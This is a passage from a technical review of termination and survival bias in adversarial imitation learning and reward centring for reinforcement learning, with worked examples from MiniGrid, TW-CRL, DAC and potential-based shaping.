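Jena and colleagues ran their experiments in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent can turn left or right or move forward. Suppose the agent stands directly below the goal, facing it. It turns right and moves forward, which earns −2R and leaves it diagonal to the goal. It then turns left, moves forward and turns left again. These are the first three of the four steps on the shortest route to the goal, and they earn 3R. The agent now faces the goal from the side and can repeat the sequence in mirror image. Each pass takes five steps and gains R in total. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth 18.8R,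 while entering the goal is worth R.

An expert whose path loops causes a similar problem. Suppose the expert walks once round a table before leaving the room, and the state does not record how many laps the agent has done. Every step of a lap is then an expert action, so an agent that circles the table forever receives R from the oracle at every step.

A real discriminator handles both cases better than the oracle does. As an agent repeats a loop, the loop's steps become much more common in its data than in the expert's, and their reward falls. With a fully trained discriminator, the neutral reward averages zero or less over the agent's steps, so the agent gains nothing by looping forever. The step into the goal, which a looping agent never takes, gets a very high reward. The negative average that discourages looping can also make an early exit attractive.

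### Agents that cannot yet follow the expert

The oracle also gives the right action in every state, including states the expert never visited and the demonstrations therefore don't cover. A discriminator can penalise whatever the agent does in an unfamiliar corner of the room, because the state itself is unlike the expert's.

Suppose the agent needs k such steps to rejoin the expert's route and m more to reach the goal. Without discounting, recovering is worth (m − k)R, and ending the episode at once with a wrong action is worth −R. With k = 8 and m = 4, recovering is worth −4R, so the agent gets more reward by ending the episode in the lava. The same is true whenever k exceeds m + 1, even though the expert would presumably have wanted the agent to recover.

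Even on the expert's route, an agent that picks the expert's action with probability q earns an average reward of (2q − 1)R per step, which is positive only when q is above one half. An untrained agent choosing at random among the six actions in these experiments picks the expert's action about one time in six, so it averages −0.67R per step. Two more steps at that rate already lose more reward than walking into lava. The early-exit argument holds for an agent that can already imitate the expert, but termination bias does most of its harm before the agent has learned to do so.

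Chirra, Teoh and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). On simulated robots whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, the neutral reward did slightly better than the positive one. On small arcade games whose episodes varied in length, the neutral reward and log D both did poorly. They attribute the poor results to mostly negative rewards, which encouraged agents to end episodes early.

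They also measured the logarithm of the expert's share of each step divided by the agent's, which the neutral reward estimates. During training on a version of Space Invaders, a large fraction of the values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. The agents in those runs were training on other reward formulas, but the neutral reward would have been negative for most of their steps.

Chirra and colleagues used a language model to write and refine 200 candidate formulas, judging each by how closely the trained agent matched the expert. In terms of D, the best one is

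D³/(D² + (1 − D)²)

This formula beat the established ones on the arcade games and on most measures for the robots. Its reward is never negative. A perfect imitator earns 0.25 per step, which at γ = 0.99 has the same effect as a penalty of 25 for ending the episode. This is useful in arcade games, where a player who survives keeps scoring. None of the test tasks ended on success, so the results do not show whether an agent trained on this formula would loiter near a goal.

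### The MiniGrid experiments

Jena and colleagues compared the neutral reward with the positive and negative ones and with their own version of DAC. The expert was a trained agent, and the positions and colours of objects changed between episodes, so memorising a route was not enough. Each method had the same 1,000 demonstrations and three training runs per task. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal, while the other three tasks can also end in failure.

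| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | DAC | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

On the three tasks with a wrong ending, the average success rate was 95% for the neutral reward, 87% for log D and 57% for DAC. The neutral reward's lead over log D is small given how few runs there were. In GoToDoor, it is two or three episodes out of 60. Episode lengths offer some further support. In GoToDoor, agents trained on log D finished sooner on average and succeeded less often, which would be expected if some went to the nearest door.

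The neutral reward's complete success over the positive one is harder to interpret, because a good agent finishes quickly in all five tasks. A reward that is negative early in training pushes the agent to finish quickly anyway, and in Empty a constant penalty with no demonstrations had also succeeded every time. A fair test also needs tasks in which a good agent keeps the episode going. *DERAIL* includes one task of each kind. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a method with a fixed preference for ending or continuing does badly on one of them.

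In Wang's experiments with PPO, which Jena and colleagues also used, three robots that had to stay upright scored about zero when trained with the neutral reward. Varying the number of demonstrations between one and twenty did not help. The MiniGrid agents had far more demonstrations and needed only about ten correct steps, so imitation probably became worthwhile for them much sooner than it would for a robot learning to walk.

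### Lava and goal in one absorbing state

Jena and colleagues expected DAC to struggle in tasks that can end in several ways. They argue that if most of the expected return comes from the absorbing state, an agent may not distinguish the expert's route from any other that ends at a similar time.

DAC keeps some of the information. The return that Kostrikov and colleagues define includes both the reward for the last real step, r(s_T, a_T), and the learned reward for the absorbing state. Stepping into lava and stepping onto the goal are different state-action pairs, so the discriminator can score them differently. An agent that matched the expert's whole occupancy measure would also touch lava as often as the expert does, so sharing the absorbing state does not, in principle, prevent perfect imitation.

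The difficulty is one of size, since the agent receives the reward for the last step once and the absorbing state's reward at every step afterwards. Suppose the expert usually finishes sooner than the agent, so the absorbing state has a learned reward of 1. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 99 on the step that ends the episode. Let the lava be one step away and the goal nine, with a reward of zero on each step towards the goal. If D is 0.001 for the step into the lava, its neutral reward is −6.9:

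Lava: −6.9 + 99 = 92.1

Goal: 0.99⁸ × 99 = 91.4

Entering the lava gives a higher return than reaching the goal, even though the discriminator assigns almost no probability to the expert entering it. The goal becomes the better choice only when D falls below about 0.0005. If the absorbing state's reward were zero, the lava's return would be 6.9 lower than the goal's. A shared absorbing state is therefore most dangerous when the agent is slower than the expert, because the learned reward then favours any quick ending.

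DAC's success rate of 0.26 in GoToDoor fits the objection well, since an agent that ignored the doors' colours would succeed about a quarter of the time. But DAC also failed in 17% of episodes in DoorKey, which has no wrong ending to confuse with the right one. Jena and colleagues suggest that DAC converges slowly because its reward for the terminal state is unstable, and slow convergence could also have lowered its scores on the other tasks.

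Jena and colleagues' DAC also differs from the published algorithm, which reuses old experience. They considered it unfair to compare such a method with ones that learn only from recent attempts, so they wrote a version without reuse. They don't specify which discriminator reward their version used. The published DAC already uses the neutral reward, so the comparison should have been between the neutral reward with a learned absorbing state and the neutral reward without one. The experiment shows that one implementation had trouble with several endings, but not how much of the trouble came from sharing the absorbing state.

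One possible fix is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state. DAC already has a marker for the absorbing state and could add a second marker for failure. If every demonstration ended in success, the failure state would appear only in the agent's data, and its reward would become strongly negative. The agent would then have a lasting reason to avoid lava without also having a reason to avoid the goal. This requires software that reports how each episode ended.

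### Learning from failed runs

In some tasks a failure does not end the episode. A robot that pushes an object off the table can keep moving its arm until the time limit, but it can no longer complete the task. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, call such situations trap states. Once the agent is in one, every action leads to another trap state, and the environment gives no penalty for the mistake.

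Their method learns a reward from successful and failed runs together. It starts with successful demonstrations and adds the agent's own runs, sorted by outcome, as training proceeds. States late in a successful run are probably close to the goal, and states late in a failed run are probably close to a trap. The method expresses this with a weight that rises with the time step t in a run of T steps:

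w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1)

The number α controls how sharply the weight concentrates at the end. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5, 0.97 at step 8 and 1 at step 10. A network then learns to predict w(t) for states in successful runs and −w(t) for states in failed ones. If a state is equally common in both at the same time step, the two targets cancel, so the early steps that every run shares receive roughly zero reward.

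The preprint of *TW-CRL* assumes that the last state of every failed run is a trap. The published version (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the last state is more likely to be a trap than a random state from the same run. The weaker assumption is safer because a run can also fail by running out of time one step from the goal. The method would still penalise the states near the goal in that run, and successful runs through the same states would have to outweigh the error.

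Li and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks, including two mazes with hidden traps. GAIL and AIRL received the same successful demonstrations, but had no information about which of their own runs had failed. The figures are average returns, and higher is better:

| Task | TW-CRL | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze (no added traps) | 273 | 139 | 208 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253 | 159 | 160 |
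| TrapMaze-v2 | 201 | 114 | 49 |
| PandaPush | −35 | −99 | −97 |

Maps of the learned rewards in the first trap maze show why GAIL and AIRL had trouble there. Both gave high rewards to places on the demonstrated path and did not single out the traps. TW-CRL gave the traps low rewards, and because it put little weight on early steps, its agents could also take shortcuts that were not in the demonstrations.

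Failure data probably accounts for only part of TW-CRL's advantage. The method also did better in the maze without added traps. When Li and colleagues trained it on successful runs alone, it learned more slowly in the trap mazes and ended slightly lower, with a larger difference in the harder maze. Replacing the weights with a constant +1 and −1 also hurt performance. Having runs sorted into successes and failures is itself an advantage, because someone has to write the rule that decides which runs count as successful. For tasks without a clear success signal, Li and colleagues propose a threshold on the total reward, which assumes that a suitable reward already exists.

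The method still has the problem of the constant, because the learned reward at a state depends on how many successful and failed runs pass through it. With 35 of each, a state where w = 0.33 has an average target of zero. With 35 successes and 350 failures, the average is −0.27, although the state is no worse than before. The whole reward therefore shifts downwards early in training, when most runs fail. This does no harm in the task that Li and colleagues define, because an agent that reaches the goal stays there until the time limit, so every episode has the same length. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the shift would matter, and an agent could also collect the positive rewards near the goal by waiting beside it.

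*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trains a model to score how an episode ended, between 0 and 1. In one experiment, it trains robots using only this score as the reward, given at the end of the episode, so they get no reward for time spent near the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot completes the handover of a microphone, but the microphone then falls, and the outcome counts as a failure.

### Accounting for failure without a learned reward

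*Arrive and Survive*, the paper on contrastive reinforcement learning, instead uses one bit as its only sign of failure, which reports an event such as a fall or a collision. The method has no expert and infers no reward function, so it is not inverse reinforcement learning.

The standard method samples goals from the part of a run before the failure and gives every run the same total weight, however short it was. The paper restores the missing weight through what it calls survival mass, the share of the discounted future that lies before the failure. For a run that fails after L steps, this share is

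Z = 1 − γ^L

At γ = 0.99, Z is 0.18 for a run that fails after 20 steps and 0.95 for one that fails after 300. The standard method ignores Z, which inflates the shorter run's contribution by a factor of 5.5 and the longer run's by 1.05. The corrected method multiplies each run's contribution by Z when it learns which goals an action leads to. A small additional network predicts Z for each action, and the policy adds log Z to that action's score. This lowers the score by 1.70 when Z = 0.18 and by 0.05 when Z = 0.95.

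The corrected method increased average time at the goal in all twelve test tasks, though only modestly in three. On one humanoid task, time at the goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of a possible 1,000. The agent reached the goal in a larger share of episodes in seven tasks and a smaller share in five, so some of the improvement came from agents that stayed upright after arriving. Most of the gain came from adding log Z to the policy's score. In a test on the same humanoid task with smaller networks, this raised time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, while reweighting the runs without it raised the time to only 28.

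The paper discusses representing failure as an absorbing state but does not use this approach. Its method learns by contrasting the goal that followed an action with goals that followed other actions, and a failure state shared by many runs would need special treatment in those contrasts. A user also would not ask the agent to reach failure. Modelling the probability of survival with a separate network avoids both problems, and that network can treat a time-out as survival rather than as a crash.

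Increasing the weight on log Z from 1 to 5 generally made the agents survive longer, but its effect on reaching the goal varied between tasks. A larger weight therefore acts much like an added survival bonus. The paper keeps the weight at 1 because that value follows from the accounting. An engineer who adds a constant to a learned reward has no such value to start from.

In these tasks, reaching the goal never ends an episode. The agent either stays there or receives a new goal, so the correction only has to distinguish failure from continued survival. In GoToDoor, both correct and wrong doors end the episode, so a single failure bit would be enough only if the software set it for the wrong doors and left it unset for the correct one.

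## Reward centring and how to make it safe when episodes end

If an engineer has no good reason to add one constant rather than another, the training algorithm can set it. Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward per step, b, from every reward. Adding c to every reward also raises the average by c, so the subtraction removes the offset. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied the method in tasks that never end, where a constant cannot change the best policy. They used it to speed up learning, not to address survival bias or termination bias.

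### A large number that every state shares

In a task that never ends, the value of a state under a policy π is the sum of three parts:

v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

Here r(π) is the policy's average reward per step, which in these tasks does not depend on the starting state. The differential value ṽ(s) is the undiscounted sum of each future reward's difference from that average. The error e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

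Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves from A to B to C and back to A forever. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. Centring subtracts 1/(1 − γ) from every value:

| State | Value, γ = 0.9 | Value, γ = 0.99 | Centred, γ = 0.9 | Centred, γ = 0.99 | Differential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 101.0 | 1.07 | 1.0 | 1 |
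| B | 8.97 | 99.0 | −1.03 | −1.0 | −1 |
| C | 9.96 | 100.0 | −0.04 | 0.0 | 0 |

An agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, so only the differences matter, and here they are never much larger than 2. But when γ = 0.99, a learner that starts with estimates of zero has to raise all three estimates to about 100, where a 1% error in one of them is half the largest difference. With centring, the rewards become 2, −1 and −1, and the values stay close to zero whatever the discount factor.

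Centring greatly reduced the size of the learned values in a queueing task, in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on a limited supply of free servers. At γ = 0.99, the values the agent learned for its preferred actions had a typical size of 268 without centring and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434 and 0.51. The centred learner performed at least as well as the ordinary one at every discount factor.

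Naik and colleagues then tested five versions of the queueing task, each with a different constant between −8 and 8 added to every reward. The ordinary learner behaved very differently from one version to the next, while the centred learner hardly changed. All five versions have the same best policy, so a constant can make a task harder to learn without giving the agent a wrong incentive.

### Estimating the average

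The simplest estimate is a running average, which moves b a small fraction β of the way towards each new reward:

b ← b + β(r − b)

The running average works if the agent collects its data with the policy it is evaluating, but many algorithms learn about one policy from data collected with another. In one of the paper's tests, the policy under evaluation had an average reward of 0.25, but the running average settled at around 0.5 because the data came from a policy that visited higher-reward states more often.

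The alternative that Naik and colleagues recommend uses the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the current value estimate and the target for it:

δ = r − b + γV(s′) − V(s)

The algorithm moves both V(s) and b in the direction of δ, with a separate learning rate for b. In the same test, this brought b much closer to 0.25. It does not always remove the whole average. For a version that keeps a table of n state-action values, and assuming the agent visits all n equally often, b settles at

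ηn/(1 − γ + ηn)

times the true average, where η is the learning rate for b divided by the learning rate for the values. With n = 100, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 99%.

An inaccurate b is tolerable in a task that never ends, because the error only adds a constant offset. Learning without centring is the same as setting b to zero.

### Larger tasks without episodes

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centring on 15 simulated robot tasks. Five had no resets. In another five, the simulator reset the robot after a fall, with a 10-point penalty. In the last five, the robot decided when to reset. Rewards after a reset still counted towards the return.

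The table shows the average gain in reward per step over ten runs of each task, as a percentage of the uncentred algorithm's improvement over random actions. The last column leaves out Swimmer, a task in which a jointed robot swims forwards.

| Algorithm | All 15 tasks | Without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

SAC's gain on Swimmer alone was 2,273%. The uncentred algorithms did only slightly better than random actions on that task, and dividing by that small lead makes any improvement look large. The last column is therefore a better guide to what centring usually adds. On six Atari games, DQN gained 11% on average.

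Centring made a much bigger difference when Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward. On Humanoid with resets after falls, three of the four uncentred algorithms did worse than random actions, and the fourth, PPO, lost 46% of its lead over random actions. With centring, the four algorithms lost between 2% and 8% of that lead.

The results for high discount factors were less consistent. When γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999 on the same Humanoid task, DDPG lost 75% of its lead without centring and 3% with it. But on a four-legged robot that never reset, SAC lost 41% with or without centring. Naik and colleagues had found no such losses in their smaller tasks.

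### Centring when the episode can end

Naik and colleagues warn against plain centring in episodic tasks. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the average reward is −1 under every policy. Centring turns every reward into zero, so wandering becomes as good as reaching the goal. In Cart Pole, where every step earns +1, centring also turns every reward into zero, so the agent has no reason to keep the pole up.

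Centring can also reverse a preference, as it does with the earlier options S (two rewards of 3) and L (four rewards of 2). Suppose the agent does not discount and always chooses L, so that b = 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes S the better option, so the agent switches to S. This raises b to 3, which makes S worth 0 and L worth −4, so the agent stays with S. The outcome is the same at γ = 0.9, where S is worth 0 and L is worth −3.439.

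A short calculation shows where this process leads in general. Suppose the agent plays one episode after another and b is the average over all the steps. De Asis and colleagues use a similar unbroken stream of episodes in their proofs. Over many episodes, the total reward divided by the total number of steps approaches

b = E[G]/E[T]

where E[G] is the policy's expected return without discounting and E[T] is its expected episode length. Centring changes the expected return of any policy π′ to

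E[G′] − bE[T′]

For the current policy this is zero, by the definition of b. A different policy looks better if its centred return is positive, which is the case exactly when

E[G′]/E[T′] > b

Switching to that policy raises b, and the comparison starts again from the higher average. The process can stop only at a policy with the highest ratio of expected return to expected length. If the average b follows the policy, centring therefore leads the agent to maximise reward per step rather than reward per episode. S earns 3 per step and L earns 2.

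The derivation assumes that the policies eventually end their episodes and that training finds the best policy for each value of b. With discounting, the ratio is only an approximate guide, because b weights all steps equally while the return gives later steps less weight.

Reward per step can be the right goal when a new episode starts immediately and only time is limited. Two episodes of S then take as long as one of L and earn 12 instead of 8. This might suit a machine that sorts parcels all day. For a robot that breaks when it falls, a high reward per step before the fall doesn't make up for the damage.

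Wan and colleagues measured how far the two goals can diverge, using algorithms without centring. They trained some policies on a continuing version of each task, which carries on after a fall, and others on an episodic version, which ends there. They then ran both for 10,000 steps on the continuing version. On Humanoid, the policy SAC learned from the continuing version earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times, while the one it learned from the episodic version earned 6.16 and fell about once. The 10-point penalty for a fall was evidently too small to make caution worthwhile.

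Raising that cost favours longer episodes. If every end has a cost of K, the ratio becomes (E[G] − K)/E[T]. This is (6 − K)/2 for S and (8 − K)/4 for L, so L is better once K exceeds 4. In the Humanoid task, raising the cost of a fall from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls from 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, while its reward per step, excluding that cost, stayed at about 7.6. However, an engineer who wants to maximise reward per episode would have to find a suitable K for every task.

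### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Potential-based shaping can centre rewards without choosing K by hand. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some potential Φ. Ng and colleagues proved that it is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the guarantee requires when episodes end. For an episode of T steps, the added rewards have a discounted sum of

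γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1))

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The shaped return is

G + γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀) because it does not choose the starting state. But its actions determine where and when the episode ends, so γ^TΦ(s_T) can change which policy is best. Setting Φ(s_T) to zero removes this term.

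In an example from Grześ, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000, and another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. Leaving out a term they share, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to omit the shaping reward on the last step, but Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states just before the end.

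An engineer can set a fixed potential to zero at the end of an episode. A learned potential is not guaranteed to be zero there, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends explicitly setting it to zero. The same applies to centring, where the algorithm keeps updating b.

### A terminal value for centred rewards

Centring fits this scheme if the potential is the same number in every state before the end. De Asis and colleagues set

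Φ(s) = b/(1 − γ) before the end, and Φ = 0 at the end

On an ordinary step, the shaping reward is

γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = −b

which is the usual subtraction. On the last step, the first term disappears and the shaping reward is −b/(1 − γ). An algorithm can produce the same result by subtracting b on the last step as usual and giving the end a value of −b/(1 − γ) instead of zero:

−b + γ × (−b/(1 − γ)) = −b/(1 − γ)

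Plain centring subtracts b from every reward before the episode ends but leaves the absorbing state's rewards at zero. The repair subtracts b from those rewards too, so the terminal value is −b/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving −b on every step forever.

Options S and L show that the repair works. With b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the end is worth −20. The centred rewards are 1 and 1 for S, and four zeros for L:

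S: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (−20) = −14.3

L: 0 + 0.6561 × (−20) = −13.122

L leads by 1.178, the same margin as with the original rewards. Both returns are 20 lower, and the return of an episode of any length would also fall by 20, because the total subtraction is always b/(1 − γ).

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) had already described a constant reward shift as a potential that stays constant until the episode ends, when it must be zero. They noted that earlier work on shifting rewards had left out this condition. De Asis and colleagues went further by letting the algorithm learn the constant during training.

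### One bias for the whole value function

The terminal value −b/(1 − γ) involves a division by zero when γ = 1, although many tasks with episodes need no discounting. De Asis and colleagues avoid the division by treating centring as part of the value estimate. They write

V(s) = V^Δ(s) + b

where V^Δ(s) is a centred value that differs between states and b is a single number that all states share. The value of the end must be zero, so its centred value is −b. Substituting this form into the temporal-difference error gives

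δ = r − (1 − γ)b + γV^Δ(s′) − V^Δ(s)

on an ordinary step and

δ = r − b − V^Δ(s)

on the last one. This b is a typical value, not a typical reward. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives the quantity that the discounted version subtracts from each reward, so the two versions make the same updates if their learning rates for b differ by the same factor.

When γ = 1, b is subtracted only at the last step, so the constant now enters once per episode however many steps the episode has, as it does in utility theory. With b = 2, S returns 6 − 2 = 4 and L returns 8 − 2 = 6, so L's return is still higher by 2.

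Most neural networks already contain bias terms, but a network that outputs one value per action usually has a separate bias for each output, and each bias has to learn this constant separately. Naik and colleagues add that an ordinary bias changes together with all the other weights and does not generally settle at r(π)/(1 − γ). The method of De Asis and colleagues instead uses one bias for all states and actions and gives it its own learning rate.

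The number that b approaches is harder to interpret than in a task that never ends. With the terminal value included, the centred value of each state is v(s) − b/(1 − γ), and these values average zero when b is 1 − γ times the average of v(s). At γ = 0.9, the four states of option L have values of 6.878, 5.42, 3.8 and 2, so b would be about 0.45. De Asis and colleagues leave the terminal value out of their derivation. They describe the number as the average, over the states the agent visits, of each state's value divided by the discounted number of steps left, which for option L would be 2, the reward per step.

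Every b gives the same ranking of policies, so this disagreement affects only how much centring helps the learner. But it means b is not a reliable estimate of the average reward once the algorithm includes the correct terminal value.

De Asis and colleagues also prove that learning converges for a fixed policy when the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, with or without discounting. The proof requires that no combination of the other features can reproduce the shared bias. A table with one entry per state violates this condition, because raising every entry by 1 has the same effect as raising b by 1. Only the sum V^Δ(s) + b then has a unique solution, and the split between the two parts depends on their initial values and learning rates.

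### Where the repaired method helped

De Asis and colleagues first compared ordinary and centred Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and γ = 0.9. They ran each learner 100 times. Centring considerably increased the rate at which the agent completed episodes when the reward was −1 per step, but made almost no difference when the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

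De Asis and colleagues expected this because centring reduces how far the value estimates must move from their starting values. Under the best policy, values in the first grid range from −8.5 at the start to −1 beside the goal. In the second they range from 0.17 to 1, which is already close to the usual starting estimate of zero. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner shaped by a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial values include that potential. Centring therefore resembles starting all the estimates near their average, though not exactly, because b changes during training. In the second grid, the main difficulty may also have been finding the goal at all, which centring does not help with.

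The larger tests used streaming algorithms, which learn from each step once and then discard it. Each result is an average over 30 runs at γ = 0.99:

| Tasks | Centring helped | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| MinAtar (simplified Atari games) | Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, SpaceInvaders | Breakout |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | Ant, HalfCheetah | Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d |
| Reacher with −1 per step | easy and hard versions | none |

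Ant and HalfCheetah had the largest returns of the five MuJoCo robots, which fits the explanation from the grid worlds. To test that explanation directly, De Asis and colleagues designed the Reacher task, in which an arm moves to a target. They made the hard version by shrinking the target, which lengthens the episodes and spreads out the values.

Centring never did worse than the ordinary algorithm in these tests, but the comparison somewhat favours centring. In the larger tasks, De Asis and colleagues tried six learning rates for b and reported the best, while the ordinary algorithm has no such setting to tune. A very low rate also makes the two algorithms nearly identical, so centring with a tuned rate should rarely do worse.

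The experiments show that the repaired method can speed up learning, but they do not include plain centring with a terminal value of zero. The evidence that the repaired method leaves the best policy unchanged comes from the mathematics.

### The same best policy can be harder to find

The guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that an agent will find it. With γ = 0.99 and b = −1, the repair gives every end a value of 100. Once the value estimates are accurate, the other states' values have also risen by 100, so the end has no special attraction. Early in training, however, the other estimates are still near zero, so any ending the agent reaches looks much better than continuing. If b is positive, every ending, including the goal, looks much worse than continuing at first.

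Müller and Kudenko observed this problem on a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. They added 1 to every reward to cancel the penalty, which at γ = 0.95 created a bonus of about 20 at the end of the episode. In some runs the agent found the best route very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode, and never learned to reach the goal.

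Their software had set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal. Grześ recommends this whenever an episode stops, and it is correct if the learner also counts no reward after that point. But a time limit is a truncation, and an algorithm should normally add its estimate of the future reward there. If it does, the potential has to keep its ordinary value at the time limit, which removes the misleading bonus.

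Müller and Kudenko also tried different constants in Cart Pole and Mountain Car, with ten training runs for each. In Mountain Car, adding 1 to each reward of −1 produced the best policies, and leaving the rewards alone was the only other setting that reliably solved the task. In Cart Pole, adding any positive constant made the agents drop the pole almost immediately. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 per step also adds a bonus of 100 for ending the episode. Balancing the pole was still the best policy, but the agents did not learn it during training. Constants of zero or below, including the −1 that would cancel Cart Pole's reward, worked well.

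Centring lowers positive rewards and raises negative ones, so it shifts the constant in the direction that worked in both tasks. An unsuitable starting value for b, or a b that changes quickly, could still mislead the agent for a while. At γ = 0.99, changing b by 0.1 changes the terminal value by 10.

### A bias already in the reward

The repair does not change how policies rank under the engineer's reward, so if that ranking already favours long or short episodes for the wrong reasons, it will still do so.

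The perfect imitator earns 0.693 on every step under the positive discriminator reward. At γ = 0.99, its return is 43.9 for 100 steps and 6.6 for 10. Repaired centring with b = 0.693 reduces every reward to zero and gives the end a value of −69.3. The returns become −25.4 for 100 steps and −62.7 for 10. The longer episode still leads by 37.3, so the survival bias is as strong as before.

Plain centring, with a value of zero at the end, would make both returns zero and remove the incentive to prolong the episode. It would do this only because it changes how policies are ranked, which is the fault the repair corrects.

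## Centring and shifting learned rewards in practice

Plain centring can change which policy is best when episodes can end, so it is a poor choice for a reward an engineer has set carefully. With a learned reward, that change may be welcome, because the reward's overall level may come from the reward formula or the state of the discriminator. Several imitation methods therefore shift the learned reward during training. Some aim for an average of zero, one aims for a positive average, and another sets the maximum to zero.

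### A mean of zero

The simplest proposal is to give the learned reward a mean of zero, since the agent should then have no net reason to prolong or end the episode. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an adversarial method that limits how far the reward can move at each update. They subtract a moving mean from the rewards before training the agent on them.

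Their justification is Doob's optimal stopping theorem, a result about fair games. If a gambler bets on a fair coin and may stop after any toss, up to some maximum number, the gambler's expected winnings are zero under every stopping rule. The theorem requires the winnings to form a martingale, meaning that their expected value after the next toss, given everything so far, equals their present value. For an agent's running total of rewards to be a martingale, the expected next reward would have to be zero at every step, whatever had happened before.

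A mean of zero over all steps guarantees much less. Take an episode with three rewards of −1 followed by three of +1. With γ = 0.9, its return is

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = −0.73

If the negative rewards come first, an agent that can leave at once for 0 will do so. If the positive rewards come first, the full episode is worth 0.73, so the agent stays. If it can also leave halfway, it collects the three positive rewards, worth 2.71, and leaves before the negative ones. Removing the discount doesn't solve the problem. The full episode is then worth 0 in either order, but when the positive rewards come first, leaving halfway is still worth 3.

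Rewards with a mean of zero can also leave an incentive to terminate in some places. Suppose half the vehicles in a traffic simulation drive on a quiet road and earn +1 per step, while the other half drive round a busy roundabout and earn −1. The mean is zero, yet the vehicles in the roundabout gain by leaving the road. Centring removes the average incentive to continue or stop, but not the incentive at each state.

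No useful reward could meet the theorem's condition for every policy. If the expected next reward were zero in every state whatever the agent did, all actions would be equally good and the agent would have nothing to learn. The condition can hold for one policy at a time, but training changes the policy.

Han and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one on four simulated robots, and theirs scored higher in 30 of 32 settings. They did not report runs without the centring, so these results support the algorithm as a whole.

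### Whose average

An engineer who centres a learned reward must also decide whose steps to average. In the earlier example with two kinds of step, 90% of the expert's steps and 10% of the agent's were of kind A. The neutral rewards for A and B depend heavily on which average the engineer subtracts:

| Average subtracted | Reward for A | Reward for B | Agent's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
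| none | 2.20 | −2.20 | −1.76 | 1.76 |
| the agent's | 3.96 | −0.44 | 0 | 3.52 |
| the expert's | 0.44 | −3.96 | −3.52 | 0 |
| both, weighted equally | 2.20 | −2.20 | −1.76 | 1.76 |

Subtracting the agent's average reward makes its current behaviour worth about as much as ending the episode, and any improvement is worth more. Subtracting the expert's average doubles the penalty on the agent's current behaviour, which strengthens termination bias. Subtracting the pooled average changes nothing here, because the expert and agent halves cancel.

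Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, normalised the rewards that AIRL learned from expert play, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards on the discriminator's latest training sample. AIRL normally draws half of this sample from the expert and half from the agent. If the mean covers both halves, centring may do little about termination bias, as the last row of the table shows.

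Tucker and colleagues normalised the learned rewards, by shifting and rescaling them, to steady the training. The agent's value estimates depend on rewards from earlier versions of the reward network and go out of date whenever the network changes. The researchers argued that normalisation would leave the best policy unchanged, but this holds for the shift only if episode lengths do not depend on the policy. With eight expert episodes, their best agents came close to the expert at Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. The largest improvement came from giving the discriminator more data, and the experiments did not vary the normalisation.

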